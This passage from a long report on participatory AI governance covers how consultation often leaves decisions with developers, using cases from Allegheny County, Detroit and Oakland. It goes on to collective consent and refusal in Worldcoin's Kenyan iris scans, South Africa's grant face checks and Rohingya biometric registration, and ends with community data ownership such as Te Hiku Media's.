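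Png wants Southern actors to go beyond attending by challenging exclusive institutions, interpreting risks from their own experience and history, and offering other ways of governing, such as cooperation between Southern countries. Governments can do some of this. Png cites an estimate that Europe and North America account for 58 percent of the work on AI policy frameworks and Africa for 1.4 percent, and argues that countries need to own digital infrastructure to benefit from AI. A community gains little from a veto over a local tool if a foreign company can switch off the cloud service the tool runs on.

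But sovereignty can mean several things. A state claims authority over everyone in its territory, while an Indigenous people may claim authority that is older than the state. Png asks which of these claims international bodies treat as legitimate. The Group of 77 centres states, whereas Park (2026), in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, argues for a framework that centres Indigenous peoples.

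The claims conflict when a government wants AI data centres more than the people living near them do. Brazil's government has encouraged data centres, partly so that the country depends less on computers abroad. In 2025 the Anacé, an Indigenous people in the state of Ceará, protested against one planned for TikTok in Caucaia, and said nobody had properly consulted them. A data centre that gives Brazil more control over its computing can also weaken the Anacé's control over land and water they regard as theirs.

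National control can also threaten people's freedom. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Birhane called it "really scary" that some African governments expect AI to "leapfrog" the continent into prosperity, with little thought for free speech or freedom of movement. Birhane still wants governments to decide, but based on what is best for people at the margins. That depends on officials wanting to put those people first, and they are usually the least able to punish officials who don't.

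Dividing the decisions avoids some of these conflicts. For the cholera system, a ministry could negotiate the price with the company and set a national minimum for privacy, while the village kept its veto over the sensors. Aneja and Gupta suggest something similar for the UN, with regular regional meetings that have the mandate and money to influence its priorities. But the decision whether a data centre takes water from the river can't be divided, so if the government and the people downstream disagree, one of them has to have the final say.

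## Why does consultation so often change nothing?

Most AI projects that involve the people affected ask for their opinions but leave the decisions with the developers. Delgado, Yang and colleagues made the most detailed count in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They read 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI, and interviewed 12 of their authors.

Delgado and colleagues distinguish four levels of involvement. Developers who consult people ask for their preferences, for example by having them rank options. Developers who include people let them discuss options that already exist. In a collaboration, participants help create the options. People own a project when they also shape how the decisions are made, as at the top of Arnstein's ladder. Most of the 80 projects were consultative:

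| What happened in the project | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| People influenced the user interface, such as how the system explains its results | 80 of 80 |
| Researchers involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 of 80 |
| People had input into the model itself, such as what it optimises | 8 of 80 |
| People could rule out AI as a solution | 0 of 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 of 80 |
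| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 of 80 |

In 68 of the projects, researchers gathered preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and in 57 of those they asked only once. The zero in the table is less damning than it looks, because a team that residents had talked out of using AI would probably not have written a paper about designing an AI system.

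Newer reviews agree only in part. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applies the same four levels to 59 studies in which researchers imagined future technologies. Consultation was again the most common level, with 21 studies, but 17 reached collaboration. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory projects, classing 39 as community-led and only six as public consultation. However, it leaves out projects with no documented way for people to influence decisions, so it can't show how common they are. Even in this favourable selection, people helped define the problem in 85 projects but helped develop the model in only nine.

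A consultation may change nothing because the people consulted like the plan. But it is participation-washing if they could not have changed the decision and organisers use the consultation to make it look shared. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers against copying this practice from other fields, such as international development, where agencies had used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes.

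### Asked too late

Researchers told Delgado and colleagues that they could often discuss how to use AI with the people affected, but not whether to use it, because managers had set targets or an academic project had to fit into a single semester. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this was better than nothing. Two hours may be enough to improve a confusing screen. But if the people affected think the project addresses the wrong problem, it is usually too far along for the developers to start again.

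Specialists tend to make the technical decisions even in projects that take participation seriously. *Participatory AI* (2025), a set of case studies in the Scandinavian tradition of designing technology with its users, includes a manufacturing project in which the researchers chose the AI methods by themselves. In a farming project, farmers had no input into the artificial training data or the design of the model. Most farmers may be happy to leave the model's design to engineers, but the training data matters more to them because it can determine where a system works. Tanzania's government found this when it tried road-repair software trained on American and European roads.

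### Participation as unpaid work

Sloane and colleagues point out that billions of web users already participate in AI by contributing work to it. They label photographs when a website asks them to prove they are human, and their phones supply the movement data that Google Maps uses to predict traffic. They often do this unknowingly and without pay. Their work improves the product but gives them no say in what it is for.

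Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay participants. Payment is fair, but it doesn't guarantee frank answers. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reports that paid data workers tend to follow what they think the client wants rather than their own views. A company that hires people from 20 countries to rate its chatbot may therefore learn less about those countries than it expects.

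Lasting involvement also costs more than most budgets allow. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) report that Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) found that individuals bear much of the burden of genuine participation, in time, money and emotional effort. If these individuals give up, the developers can carry on with the original plan.

### Participants the developers chose

Developers who choose the participants can avoid their strongest critics without meaning to. One interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that the usual approach was to "just talk to some of your friends". Another team started with people it could easily contact and later regretted leaving out the groups it wanted to help.

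Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined recruitment in 37 projects and interviewed five AI researchers. Researchers usually started recruitment, most often through organisations. They tended to recruit an AI system's users or the people who supplied and labelled its data, who are not always the people the system affects most. For example, the developers of one tool for health workers left out patients. One interviewee had wanted to include another group but said the ethics approvals and other formalities could have added years to the study.

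All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts, since many organisations ignore emails from strangers and some distrust universities because of how researchers treated them in the past. But a friendly organisation is more likely to accept the project's basic idea. Kim and colleagues also found their interviewees through people they knew, and interviewed no community groups, so their study has some of the same bias.

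### One model for everyone

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that other developers adapt for particular tasks. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far any community can shape a model meant for nearly everyone.

The most common way for developers to gather outside opinions is to pay raters to compare two answers, then train the model to give more answers like the preferred one. Anthropic tried another method, asking about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for its chatbot or suggest new ones. It kept the principles that most people supported and dropped divisive ones, such as those on whether to put individual or collective good first. For its later models, Anthropic adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for, according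 to Peter and Devlin.

Consultation often changes nothing partly because companies own the models and have little reason to share control. An advisory board of critics can embarrass a company and offers it no obvious benefit. But Suresh and colleagues think a charity or government that built a universal model would also struggle, because people know most about their own circumstances. A teacher can say a great deal about how a tutoring program would work in her classroom, but has much less to go on when asked whether a chatbot should generally value respect above clarity.

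Communities also want incompatible things. The Indian organisations that advised on Samiksha, for example, disagreed about whether a health chatbot should put reassurance or accuracy first. No single default can satisfy both sides. A developer can offer different settings, but it still decides which settings exist.

Suresh and colleagues would move most participation closer to where people use the model. In a hypothetical example, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents to build a shared speech-recognition model for medicine. Each clinic could then decide with its patients whether it wanted software that listens to consultations. However, a model adapted from another keeps many of the original's flaws.

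*Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) also examines this tension. Meg Young, who worked on both papers, is fairly hopeful. In a Tech Policy Press article, Young accepts that companies and governments like to make decisions centrally and deploy one system widely, but thinks they would build more valuable AI if they started from problems that the people affected had identified.

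### Objections that don't fit the form

Pandey and Saxena offer another explanation, which applies even when officials are sincere. Drawing on James Scott, they argue that public agencies simplify what residents tell them, much as the German foresters simplified their woods:

1. An agency has to show that it consulted people, and it can show only what it has recorded.
2. Officials decide what to record before anyone speaks, when they write tenders, ethics templates and report formats. They typically ask for attendance figures and comments sorted by topic.
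3. A request to store data securely fits these categories. A demand to scrap the system doesn't, and neither does an objection to the whole idea behind it.
4. The agency can then respond to everything on its list without addressing the objections that would have limited its power most.

Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap". They think a law requiring consultation can't remove it by itself, because officials would still have to document the consultation.

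To test the idea, they analysed 22 documents about three American systems, including contracts, evaluations, local laws and a lawsuit. They noted whose words appeared, how the writers described residents' contributions and the final decision, and which known objections were missing.

#### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used an algorithm to score families reported to a hotline for suspected child mistreatment. The county wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" and counted six meetings about the project. According to an evaluation, the county consulted its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists the families scored by the algorithm among the participants.

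At the meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data, and presenters assured them that it used only data the county already had. Pandey and Saxena find no official record of a more basic objection, that the tool treats signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. The county's ethical reviewers concentrated on accuracy and found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool.

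Hotline workers could depart from the score, and they changed the results. Pandey and Saxena cite a study which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between Black and white children in the rate of cases selected for investigation. The workers' judgement reduced it to 9 percent. The families had no comparable way to correct a score.

#### Face recognition in Detroit

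In 2017, without public input or the city council's approval, Detroit's police signed a contract for face recognition to use with their camera programme, Project Green Light. Residents organised against it for years. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied that victims of crime wanted every possible tool to bring about justice, and the council extended the contract.

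Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated Petty's objection to racial surveillance as one preference that others could outweigh. They also think that speaking repeatedly without getting a real answer harms people, and cite Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted".

In 2021 the council passed a law requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology. But it included an exception for emergencies, which the police could define themselves.

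#### Oakland's surveillance law

Oakland, California, did better. After residents campaigned against a surveillance centre at the port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. A later law stops the police from acquiring surveillance technology until the council has considered the commission's advice and decided that the benefits outweigh the costs.

Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that helped Oakland partly escape the pattern of consultation that changes nothing. The city wrote the power to refuse into law before any particular consultation. The commission was independent of the police, and the police had to justify each purchase and report every year. Residents won these conditions through political organising, not better workshops.

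This was only a partial solution because the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission also can only advise, and the elected council holds the power to refuse. Pandey and Saxena don't describe any purchase that the council blocked, so their evidence shows that the procedure became stronger but not that the results changed.

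### What the documents can't show

Pandey and Saxena chose documents over interviews because officials might sincerely remember listening, while the documents show what the agency did with residents' views once it wrote them down. This method works well for studying records but provides weaker evidence about decisions. An engineer in Allegheny might have removed a variable after a conversation that nobody recorded, or someone might have raised the objection about poverty at a meeting and received a serious answer. Only interviews could reveal either event.

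The evidence that official documents omit objections is also uneven. Pandey and Saxena say they included a community-produced document for each case, but they label none of the eight Allegheny documents that way. They take the objection about poverty from a separate 2019 study of affected families. One of that study's authors had also worked on the county's report about developing the tool, so at least one developer knew of the objection, even if the official documents omit it.

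The account of the Detroit meeting relies on a radio station's report instead of official minutes. The report shows that Petty spoke and that the vote went against her, but not that the city's paperwork filtered out her objection. Tate may have understood her and given more weight to victims of crime. If so, the residents' problem was a lack of votes on the council, which changing the forms would not have fixed.

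Pandey and Saxena acknowledge that all three cases are American and involve well-organised residents. They expect the trap to operate where civil society is weaker, including in India's digital welfare system, but haven't tested this.

### Would better records help?

In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) studied documents from four urban planning projects and found that they often failed to link what people said to what developers changed. Mushkani's proposed remedy is a ledger that shows what became of each contribution.

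Suppose a wheelchair user complains that a city's image generator keeps drawing public squares with steps and no ramps. The ledger would record the complaint, the user's consent and the terms of payment. Developers would link it to the change they made, such as adding pictures of ramps to the training data, and to a test that counts ramps before and after. They would rerun the test on every new version, so that an update couldn't undo the improvement without anyone noticing. If the test remained useful, the wheelchair user could earn further credit or payment. Authorised community representatives could also hold "capability vouchers", which would let them restrict or pause a feature within limits the city had agreed to.

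The ledger would make participation-washing harder, because a city would have to point to a change to show that it had listened. It would also deal with some of the unpaid work. But Pandey and Saxena object that better records can filter out dissent more efficiently, and their objection applies to most of the ledger. If a resident says the city shouldn't use an image generator at all, developers have no improved version to test and no change to credit. The city could still fill its ledger with hundreds of entries about ramps and benches and present it as proof of public support.

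The vouchers are a better answer, because someone who can pause a feature doesn't need to persuade the developers first. Their value depends on who authorises the representatives and whether the city can take the vouchers back. Mushkani checked that the ledger's data format works, but the ledger's effect on a real project is still untested.

Another remedy is to involve people before a city buys anything. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on work in Montreal, proposes rules for commissioning and buying AI for public spaces. Contracts would cover disclosure, access for auditors and the treatment of residents' data. They would also set out when the city must reconsider the system and when its use ends.

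Consulting people before an agency signs a contract directly addresses the problem of asking too late. Allegheny County issued its request for proposals in 2014, two years before it launched the tool. Families consulted then could have challenged the use of poverty data before anyone built a model around it. In Detroit, residents could have objected to face recognition before the police signed their first contract for it.

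Pandey and Saxena, though, name tender documents among the places where officials decide in advance what counts as input. If a tender asks residents only which features they want, they still can't reject the system, just as they couldn't at a workshop. An end date on the contract helps more, because the system stops unless the city makes a case for renewal. But if the same officials can renew the contract without anyone else's approval, residents are again only being consulted.

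Pandey and Saxena still see a use for records. They want agencies to publish any demands they receive not to deploy a system, and want independent community reviewers to have funding and legal rights to see documents. A ledger of these demands, with a duty to answer them, would be useful to campaigners and journalists, but it would bind the agency only if someone outside could enforce it, for example through a legal veto.

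### When consultation is enough

Consultation can still make a system better. Mushkani's thesis also describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations in Montreal helped develop pictures of public spaces and criteria for judging them. Researchers used people's preferences to adjust an image generator, then asked residents to compare its pictures with those from the original model. The improvement was modest. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adjusted model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral.

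*Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that involving frontline users can improve performance and uncover risks that developers miss. People may also value a process that doesn't give them shared control. Prabhakar, Arora and Arora (2023), in *Participation in AI*, argue from their own experience that participants can trust a project despite unequal involvement, as long as its organisers are committed to making participation possible.

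Delgado and colleagues don't assume every project should hand over ownership. Some of the researchers they interviewed said participants have neither the time nor the wish to make every decision. In one project, which allocated resources with the help of volunteers, nobody could vote on each allocation a hundred times a day, so selected participants trained models to decide in their place. Another interviewee said full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision and having no life of their own.

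These are developers' opinions about what participants want, and Delgado and colleagues call the last one a straw man. People can want the power to stop a system without wanting to attend its design meetings. Most members of a farmers' cooperative never sit on its board, but they would object to losing their vote.

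## Can people refuse a system that is meant to help them?

A farmer who never attends a cooperative's meetings can still vote against a contract. Most people an AI project is meant to help have no such vote. The simplest way to test their power is to ask what would happen if they said no. They have decision power if the project would stop or change, but not if it would go ahead and they would lose something they need.

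People can say no individually or as a group. With individual consent, each person accepts or declines, usually by signing a form or ticking a box. With collective consent, a group decides by its own procedures and the decision covers all its members. Neither kind of consent means much unless people can go without the system and still get food, money or medical care. The eye patients Radhakrishnan met in southern India signed consent forms, but anyone who declined had no other care available.

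### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have the most developed right to collective consent. The United Nations (2007) included it in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which doesn't bind states in the way a treaty does. Six articles mention free, prior and informed consent, in connection with:

- moving people off their land (Article 10)
- cultural, intellectual and religious property that outsiders have taken (Article 11)
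- new laws and administrative measures (Article 19)
- land that others have taken, used or damaged (Article 28)
- the storage of hazardous materials (Article 29)
- projects that affect land and resources, such as mines (Article 32)

In *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, explains what "free", "prior" and "informed" require. "Free" means that nobody threatens or manipulates the people concerned, or restricts their access to existing services. They choose their own representatives and help decide how the consultation will work. "Prior" means that outsiders approach them while the project is still an idea and give them time to decide in their own way. "Informed" means that they get accurate information in a language they understand, including the project's purpose, its possible harms and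 whether it is reversible.

"Consent" is an explicit agreement to each stage of the project, with chances to review it later. The people may also propose an alternative, because accepting or rejecting somebody else's finished plan is not enough. The right to give or withhold consent belongs to the people as a whole, so a company can't obtain consent by collecting signatures from individual members.

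### Is it a veto?

Article 10 rules out relocation without consent. Articles 19 and 32 are weaker, because they oblige states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. A government can argue that it has complied if it honestly tried to get consent, even if it failed.

The Expert Mechanism thinks arguments about a "veto" undermine the idea of consent, and expects a refusal to persuade the other side not to proceed. But it accepts that states may override a refusal in exceptional cases. The state must then prove that its decision is necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and that it serves the human rights of society as a whole. Profit or government revenue is not enough. In 2014 Canada's Supreme Court set similarly strict conditions for using land over the objections of an Indigenous people that holds title to it.

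The right is therefore a strong presumption against going ahead, and how much it protects people depends on the courts. Norway's Supreme Court ruled against the Sámi reindeer herder Jovsset Ánte Sara and cited the Sámi Parliament's participation in support of its ruling, even though the Parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism warns that such rulings could discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part at all.

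### Extending consent to data and AI

The Declaration does not specifically address training data, but Indigenous organisations argue that its principles apply. In *EMRIP19* (2026), a July statement to the Expert Mechanism, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus objects to governments, academics and companies turning Indigenous languages and knowledge into datasets. It argues that clicking a box cannot count as free, prior and informed consent, because the knowledge is collective and a decision to share it should follow customary law. The Caucus also asks the Expert Mechanism for specific guidance on AI.

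At the same session, Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway wanted AI that works in Sámi languages and real influence over how developers collect and use the data, according to a United Nations transcript. Australia's representative supported Indigenous data sovereignty, with communities "defining the problem, shaping the solution, and governing the outcomes". That would cover most of the six decisions in a project, but a speech in Geneva doesn't give communities power over any of them.

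The standard is hard to apply to AI. If a company has already copied a people's stories from the internet, it is too late for prior consent. A grandson may also agree to upload his grandmother's songs when the rest of the community would not. A people that wants to share its recordings can attach conditions, such as a licence that restricts their use.

The standard is easier to apply when AI affects land. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports a warning that drones and mapping tools can expose sacred sites if nobody consults the people who live there. Kate Finn, a citizen of the Osage Nation who works with investors on Indigenous rights, told Mongabay that Indigenous peoples consistently ask that their consent be respected before data centres arrive.

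Other marginalised communities have no equivalent collective right. Residents of a Nairobi slum may have individual rights under data protection law, and can go to court, vote or protest, but they can't refuse a project as a people. The Expert Mechanism bases the Indigenous right on self-determination and the need to undo racial discrimination and dispossession. Not every affected group has that history. But anyone would benefit from hearing about a project early, in their own language, and without a threat to their existing services.

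The people in the next three cases had no recognised collective right to refuse. All three systems use biometrics, which identify people by physical features such as their faces, fingerprints or irises.

### Iris scans for tokens in Kenya

Worldcoin is a digital identity and cryptocurrency project whose operators scan people's irises with a device called the Orb. The companies behind it decided that the benefit to Kenyans would be a digital identity and tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50). More than 350,000 Kenyans signed up within a week of the launch, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*. People who refused missed out only on the tokens, so the companies argued in court that participation was voluntary.

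Kenya's data protection commissioner had questioned the project since 2022. In June of that year, the commissioner told the American company behind it, Tools for Humanity, to restrict its processing of Kenyans' data for 60 days or until it gave a clear legal basis. In September, the company's lawyers replied by email that processing would go ahead anyway. Mass sign-ups followed in July 2023, and the authorities suspended the project the next month.

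Five organisations, including the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, then went to court. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled on 5 May that the consent was not free, specific or informed. She thought the tokens could be an "irresistible incentive" for vulnerable people. The companies had given vague explanations, and local agents had often installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf. According to IAPP's *Worldcoin case a watershed moment for data protection in Kenya*, the privacy notice was in English and not Swahili, although English is the main language of less than 4 percent of Kenyans.

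Kenyan law also requires a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people's rights, before anyone starts high-risk processing. The companies said they had submitted one in June 2022, but the commissioner had found it inadequate, and Aburili held that they had not met the requirement.

She made three main orders:

1. The companies could not collect or process more biometric data in Kenya without an adequate assessment, or with consent they had obtained by offering cryptocurrency.
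2. Their earlier decision to collect the data was void.
3. They had seven days to erase the data, under the commissioner's supervision.

She declined to order the government to write guidelines on the commercial use of personal data, although The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data* reported that she had ordered them. Katiba Institute later welcomed the deletion of the data and praised the commissioner for ensuring the companies complied.

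This was a real remedy, but it came almost two years after the mass sign-ups. The people whose irises the companies had scanned did not bring the case, and only they could have complained to the commissioner. The court let the five organisations sue in the public interest, which partly made up for the lack of a collective right.

### Face checks for grants in South Africa

South Africa pays a Social Relief of Distress grant of 370 rand a month to people with little or no income. The government defined this benefit, and its social security agency, SASSA, required some recipients to pass a face check to keep it. According to a statement by Parliament, the Treasury later made biometric checks on suspicious cases a condition of the agency's funding.

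GroundUp's *SASSA's fraud management system is fraught with danger* describes how, about a week before payday in June 2024, many grant recipients learned that SASSA had "referred" them for a check. The agency had given no warning or explanation, and many didn't get that month's grant. It later emerged that SASSA suspected them of committing fraud or of being victims of it. They had to follow a link and upload a good photograph of themselves, which software compared with one in a government database.

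An honest recipient could fail in several ways. SASSA could not send the link when the Home Affairs department's service was down, and SASSA's spokesperson said people would have to ask for it again later, according to allAfrica. Holders of the old green identity book were more likely to fail because its photographs are poor, and anyone who failed had to get a new identity document. Others had no smartphone, and GroundUp's *Beneficiaries are still battling with SASSA's new biometric system* reports that the agency began a pilot for them in one city, Nelson Mandela Bay, in July 2024.

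Black Sash, a South African human rights organisation, runs a helpline for grant recipients. In June 2025 it was getting up to 35 calls a week from people who had never received the link (Damons, *Social grants go unpaid as beneficiaries struggle with SASSA's system*, 2025). Zaber and Khene attribute these calls to a lack of smartphones or data, but the helpline's manager described a failure by the agency. The calls show that the problem persisted for at least a year, but not how many people it affected, since someone who has run out of airtime may not call.

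Recipients could also have good reasons not to want the face check. According to an opinion article on allAfrica, a company the government had earlier hired to pay grants used its access to recipients' information to sell them predatory loans. But refusing the check meant losing the grant, and the published remedies were to ask for another link, get a new identity document or call a charity.

By February 2026, SASSA had reviewed 240,000 social grants and suspended 70,000 for non-compliance, according to Nozulela's *What SASSA's biometric checks mean for your social grant* (2026). These reviews covered more than face checks. Nozulela also reports that the agency claimed to have saved millions of rand. But suspending a grant saves money whether or not the recipient was entitled to it, and failing to complete a review does not prove fraud.

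### The data of Rohingya refugees

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar, which denies most of them citizenship. Hundreds of thousands fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape mass killings by Myanmar's army. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and Bangladesh's government began jointly registering the refugees, taking photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Refugees received a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services.

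Bangladesh also used the data to ask Myanmar which refugees it would accept back. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data. UNHCR saw a benefit in this, because many Rohingya have no papers to prove where they came from and the data could support their right to return. But a refugee who feared Myanmar's government might see the list as a danger.

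Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said they had thought the registration was only a count and a way to get the card and services. One of them found that, without asking, staff had ticked "yes" on an English-language receipt to sharing data with Myanmar. Only three of the 24 could read English. The one refugee staff did ask said he didn't think he could refuse and still get the card. Twenty-one hid in other camps after learning that Myanmar had cleared them for return, because they feared Bangladesh would send them back.

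UNHCR replied in its *News comment* (2021) that staff had asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, counselled people in their own languages and confirmed each family's consent at least twice. It said families who refused still got the same services. UNHCR also told Human Rights Watch that it had identified no harm to refugees from the sharing, but conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases. It had made several risk assessments, but not the "full-fledged" data protection assessment that Human Rights Watch says UNHCR's policy required.

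Twenty-four interviews can't establish what happened to hundreds of thousands of people, and Human Rights Watch did not choose the interviewees at random. Both accounts may be partly right, since an agency can let people refuse under its rules while hurried staff tick the box for them. Refugees who didn't know about the choice could not use it. UNHCR did not tell Human Rights Watch how many had refused.

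The remedy was also much weaker than in Kenya. UN agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, and nobody in Bangladesh can make Myanmar delete its copy. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that biometric data would be almost impossible to get rid of once an agency had collected or shared it.

### Refusal as a political act

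In 2025, 300 to 400 Rohingya families in two older camps refused to give fingerprints and iris scans, which UNHCR and the government wanted from everyone aged five and over. Many of the families had arrived in the early 1990s and already had UN papers. When they refused, they lost their food rations and cooking fuel, according to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025). UNHCR said they could still use health care and schools, but residents described clinics turning people away.

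The Diplomat's *No Fingerprint, No Food* (2025), an opinion article based on interviews, describes the families' reasons. They feared that the new registration would cancel their old papers and that Myanmar would get their data. Staff had also initially called the exercise voluntary. The families further objected that the new cards left out the word "Rohingya", which the old ration books had used. One elder compared this to "having a father but being forbidden to call him father".

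The Rohingya families' refusal was therefore partly a protest against how two governments and a UN agency described them. The Expert Mechanism recognises that Indigenous peoples may likewise withhold consent to express distrust of a process or a national policy, and that isolated peoples may withhold it by avoiding contact with outsiders. UNHCR had no comparable procedure for the families. It could record them as registered or unregistered, but neither category showed that they objected.

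The families held a sit-in, wrote to officials and complained to four UN human rights experts. They wanted their rations back, a written explanation of who would see their data, and an independent audit led partly by Rohingya representatives. They were still without rations when The Diplomat's reports appeared in June 2025.

UNHCR warned in its notice about the exercise that anyone who declined would be "inactivated" and get no further aid, The Diplomat reports. UNHCR also warns refugees in its *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* that refusing to let it process their data "may lead to deregistration" and the loss of protection and aid. According to the same document, more Bangladeshi authorities, including the passport department and the Election Commission, will have access to the data. Bangladesh has assured UNHCR that it won't pass this data on to Myanmar.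 But its foreign minister told parliament in 2026 that Bangladesh had shared data on 829,036 Rohingya with Myanmar, according to Burma News International's *Bangladesh shares data of over 829,000 Rohingya with Myanmar for repatriation*.

### When one group's refusal costs another

A veto can deny other people something they want. Suppose five villages share a language, and four want a speech model so that older people can use a health helpline. The fifth village refuses because the recordings include stories that only its elders may tell.

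Leaving out the stories might solve this. But if the fifth village believes the whole language belongs to all five and no outsider should have it, either that village or the other four will lose. The Expert Mechanism wants Indigenous peoples to resolve such tensions through their own institutions, which works only if the villages share an institution.

Its test of proportionality helps more when the dispute is between a community and everyone else. A state could override a small community to prevent an epidemic if nothing milder would work, but not to attract a profitable data centre. Many conflicts also disappear if people who refuse can stay out. The Rohingya families were not trying to stop anyone else from registering, so respecting their refusal would not have deprived other refugees of their cards.

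### Paying people for their data

Worldcoin's defenders can argue that $50 for a scan is a fair exchange. People sell their labour for less, and a court that bans the offer takes an option away from the poor. If people have a right to make their own mistakes, that should include selling an iris scan for too little.

This is a good objection to part of the ruling. An attractive offer is not a threat, and Karya's workers in India could validly agree to test chatbots even though they needed the pay. The order forbids a company from obtaining consent by offering cryptocurrency, apparently even from someone who fully understands the risks.

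Aburili's other reasons are stronger. People can't change their irises after a leak, whereas a worker who dislikes a job can leave it. People also can't judge a price if they don't know what they are selling, and some users had not accepted the terms themselves. Under a fairer offer, users would have the risks explained in Swahili, decide for themselves, and be able to delete their data later without giving back the money.

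### Does fraud control need compulsion?

If everyone could refuse every check, thieves could refuse them too. UNHCR argues that biometrics prevent fraud and maintain donors' confidence when money is short. In South Africa, a thief may be collecting a grant in someone else's name, and stopping the payment can protect the real recipient.

Agencies need some way to check who people are, but it doesn't have to be a face or iris scan. They could accept existing papers, offer a check in person, or keep paying until they finish investigating. The Diplomat quotes Privacy International, a campaign group, arguing that people who decide not to register should never lose access to services. That is reasonable if people have another way to prove their identity, but it goes too far if it means an agency can't ask for any proof.

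An invented example shows why it matters whether SASSA stops payments before or after it investigates. Suppose it flags 1,000 grants, of which 50 are fraudulent, and one in ten of the 950 honest recipients can't complete the face check within a month. If the agency stops payments first, 95 honest people lose 370 rand each, or 35,150 rand in total. If it keeps paying while it investigates, it loses 18,500 rand to fraud. With 200 fraudulent grants, stopping first would cost 80 honest people a total of 29,600 rand and save the agency 74,000 rand.

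The better policy therefore depends partly on how common fraud is among the flagged grants, which the agency can estimate by investigating a sample. It also depends on how much worse it is for a hungry person to lose 370 rand than for the Treasury to lose it. The Treasury can recover some of its losses later, but a family that goes without food in June can't make up for it with a double payment in July.

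## What does a community control when it owns the data or the model?

People who can refuse an AI system can keep it out of their lives, but refusing doesn't give them a better one. Some communities have therefore taken ownership of the data a system learns from, of the model itself, or of the organisation that builds it. A developer can ignore a community's advice, but it needs permission to get recordings that the community keeps on its own computers. How many of the six decisions this transfers depends on what the community owns:

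| What people own | Decisions they gain | Decisions others still make |
|---|---|---|
| Data, under a licence they wrote | The data, and a veto over some aims | The tool, the success measure and the launch |
| Data, through a cooperative | The same, with a vote for each member on the terms | The same |
| A model on their own computers | The launch, and the power to change or stop it | How the software underneath it works |
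| The organisation that builds the system | All six, as far as its funders allow | Whether a rival builds something similar |
| A personal right to royalties | None, though it brings in money | All six |

Cooperatives help because one farmer's crop records are worth almost nothing to a company, but the pooled records of ten thousand farmers may fetch a good price. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, stores people's health data and lets each person choose which research projects may use it. Its members vote on how to run the cooperative. A cooperative can also own the AI, as the European cooperative READ-COOP does with Transkribus, a program that reads old handwriting. Many of READ-COOP's members are archives and universities, so it is evidence that the legal form works, but not that poor farmers could afford it.

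### How Te Hiku Media built its own speech recognition

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster collectively owned by five Māori tribes, or iwi, and based in Kaitaia, a poor town in the far north of New Zealand. It began in 1990 as a radio station to revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. An 1867 law had made English the only language of teaching, and schools shamed and even beat children who spoke te reo. Many Māori later moved to the cities, and the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90 percent to 12 percent within a generation, according to Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022).

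The tribes decided what they wanted years before anyone considered using AI. In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that led the station to go digital, according to Te Hiku's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022). They wanted to pass on the living language, especially the speech of the Far North, to the next generation. About 84 percent of the tribes' members live outside the region. AI became useful when the station wanted to transcribe interviews with elders and found very few people who could do it.

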